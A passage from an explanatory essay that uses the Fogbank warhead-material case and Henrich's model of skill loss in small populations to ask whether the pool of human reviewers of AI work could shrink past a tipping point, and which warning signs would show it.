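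In March 2007 the agency found problems in its final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came in September 2008, a year late. The problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million for the substitute and $24 million to keep an assembly plant ready.

The NNSA denied that it had forgotten how to make Fogbank. It said that it had needed to rebuild production from scratch, that the departure of experienced staff had made this harder, and that the new material was at least as good as the old. Its answers are reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009). In a separate commentary, the Center argued that the auditors had found bad management, not a lack of expertise. Yet TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* reports that a journal published by Los Alamos, a government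 weapons laboratory, described the loss of nearly all institutional knowledge about Fogbank.

Both explanations are probably right. The agency needed time to experiment because knowledge had been lost, and poor management used up that time. GAO notes that the delay in opening the plant almost exactly matched the delay to the whole programme.

The skill of making Fogbank was slow to recover, but the NNSA eventually did so. The skill was lost because the government chose to end production, not because of a self-reinforcing shortage of experts. The case can't show how many experts would have been enough to prevent the trouble, but it does show how easily an organisation can underestimate how long it will take to recover a lost skill. The agency had already learned from an earlier warhead that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. A company that gives up human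 review and plans to restore it in an emergency relies on the same assumption. It may also find failure harder to detect, because a reviewer's missed errors can stay hidden, whereas the NNSA could test a batch of Fogbank.

### How many learners a skill needs

Anthropologists have looked for a minimum number of people who can keep a difficult skill alive. In the model that Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, proposed, everyone in a group tries to copy its most skilled member. Most learners end up worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment. A larger group is more likely to include someone who does much better, whom everyone then copies. With *N* learners, the average level of skill changes each generation by:

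change in skill = −*a* + *b* × (0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *a* is how far a typical learner falls short of the best person, *b* is how much learners vary, and ln is the natural logarithm. Skill holds steady when *N* = e^(*a*/*b* − 0.577). That takes 83 learners if *a*/*b* is 5, 616 if it is 7, and about 4,550 if it is 9. A shrinking group could therefore lose its hardest skills while its simple ones kept improving.

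Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools than Aboriginal Australians when Europeans arrived. Rising seas had cut Tasmania off from the mainland more than 10,000 years ago, which greatly reduced the number of people who could learn from one another. Archaeologists have found that bone tools became rarer and then disappeared.

The threshold in this model is the minimum number of learners needed to maintain each skill. The group's number of learners is fixed, so losing skill doesn't reduce it, and the group eventually settles on simpler tools that it can maintain. The threshold would become a tipping point if, for example, declining skill made the craft less rewarding and fewer people chose to learn it.

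Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argue that the result depends on an unrealistic assumption about how people learn. The link between population and skill disappears if people learn only from a parent or copy whatever is most common, and studies of small societies suggest that children learn mainly from their parents. A group that has lost its best teachers can also practise more, which the model doesn't include.

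Tests of the idea have given mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger ones had more varied and complex tools. But a later review by Collard and others, quoted in *Expanding the causal menu*, found that more than two thirds of tests did not support an effect of population size. In an experiment reported in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, paper planes improved over successive rounds when participants could learn from one earlier plane-maker, but not when they could learn from two or four. Having more examples may have overloaded their memory. The same paper cites a review that disputes whether Tasmanian technology became simpler.

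None of these numbers carries over to reviewers of AI work. Professionals may seek out the best teacher more than foragers do, which fits Henrich's assumption, but they can also learn from books and recordings, so one expert can teach thousands. Henrich's model is more useful for its point about difficult skills. A profession may keep enough people for routine checks but too few to pass on its hardest judgements, and a headcount alone would not show this shortage.

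### Warning signs

To show that AI oversight has a tipping point, researchers would have to show that a shortage of reviewers causes more reviewers to be lost, and that these losses are large enough to keep the pool shrinking. There is evidence for parts of this loop. Newman and colleagues' survey points to both overload and less mentoring, but it didn't measure whether teams trained fewer reviewers as a result.

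A firm can estimate its tipping point from four numbers: the hours its review takes, the hours each expert works, the share of experts who leave each year and the mentoring each newcomer needs. It should repeat the calculation regularly, because overload can change them. If tired experts start leaving at 15% a year instead of 10%, the tipping point in the example rises from 100 to 108. It rises by the same amount if constant interruptions increase the mentoring each newcomer needs from 2,000 to 3,000 hours. Both changes together would raise it to about 122.

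The most direct warning sign is that mentoring falls whenever the review backlog grows. Two others are that more reviewers leave than newly qualify, and that resignations rise with workload. The total number of experts is a poor early indicator because it can hold steady or rise while the workload grows faster. For a whole profession, the number of newly qualified people matters more than any one firm's hiring.

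These signs would show a decline but wouldn't prove that the decline causes further decline. A large organisation could test that by giving some of its short-staffed teams, chosen at random, extra reviewers for a year and reserving the time this saves for training. If those teams kept their numbers up after the help ended while the others continued to shrink, a tipping point would be a good explanation. If they shrank again, the shortage would have some other cause, such as low pay, and one year of help would not be enough.

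Shared knowledge needs different measures. Kallel and El Louadi suggest tracking contributions to public collections of knowledge and the variety of problems discussed openly. They cite a study of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, which found that activity fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Some of those discussions may have moved to private chats or company websites, where other programmers might still learn from them. To find out, researchers would need data from those private places too, and would have to distinguish people who contribute less from people who have stopped altogether.
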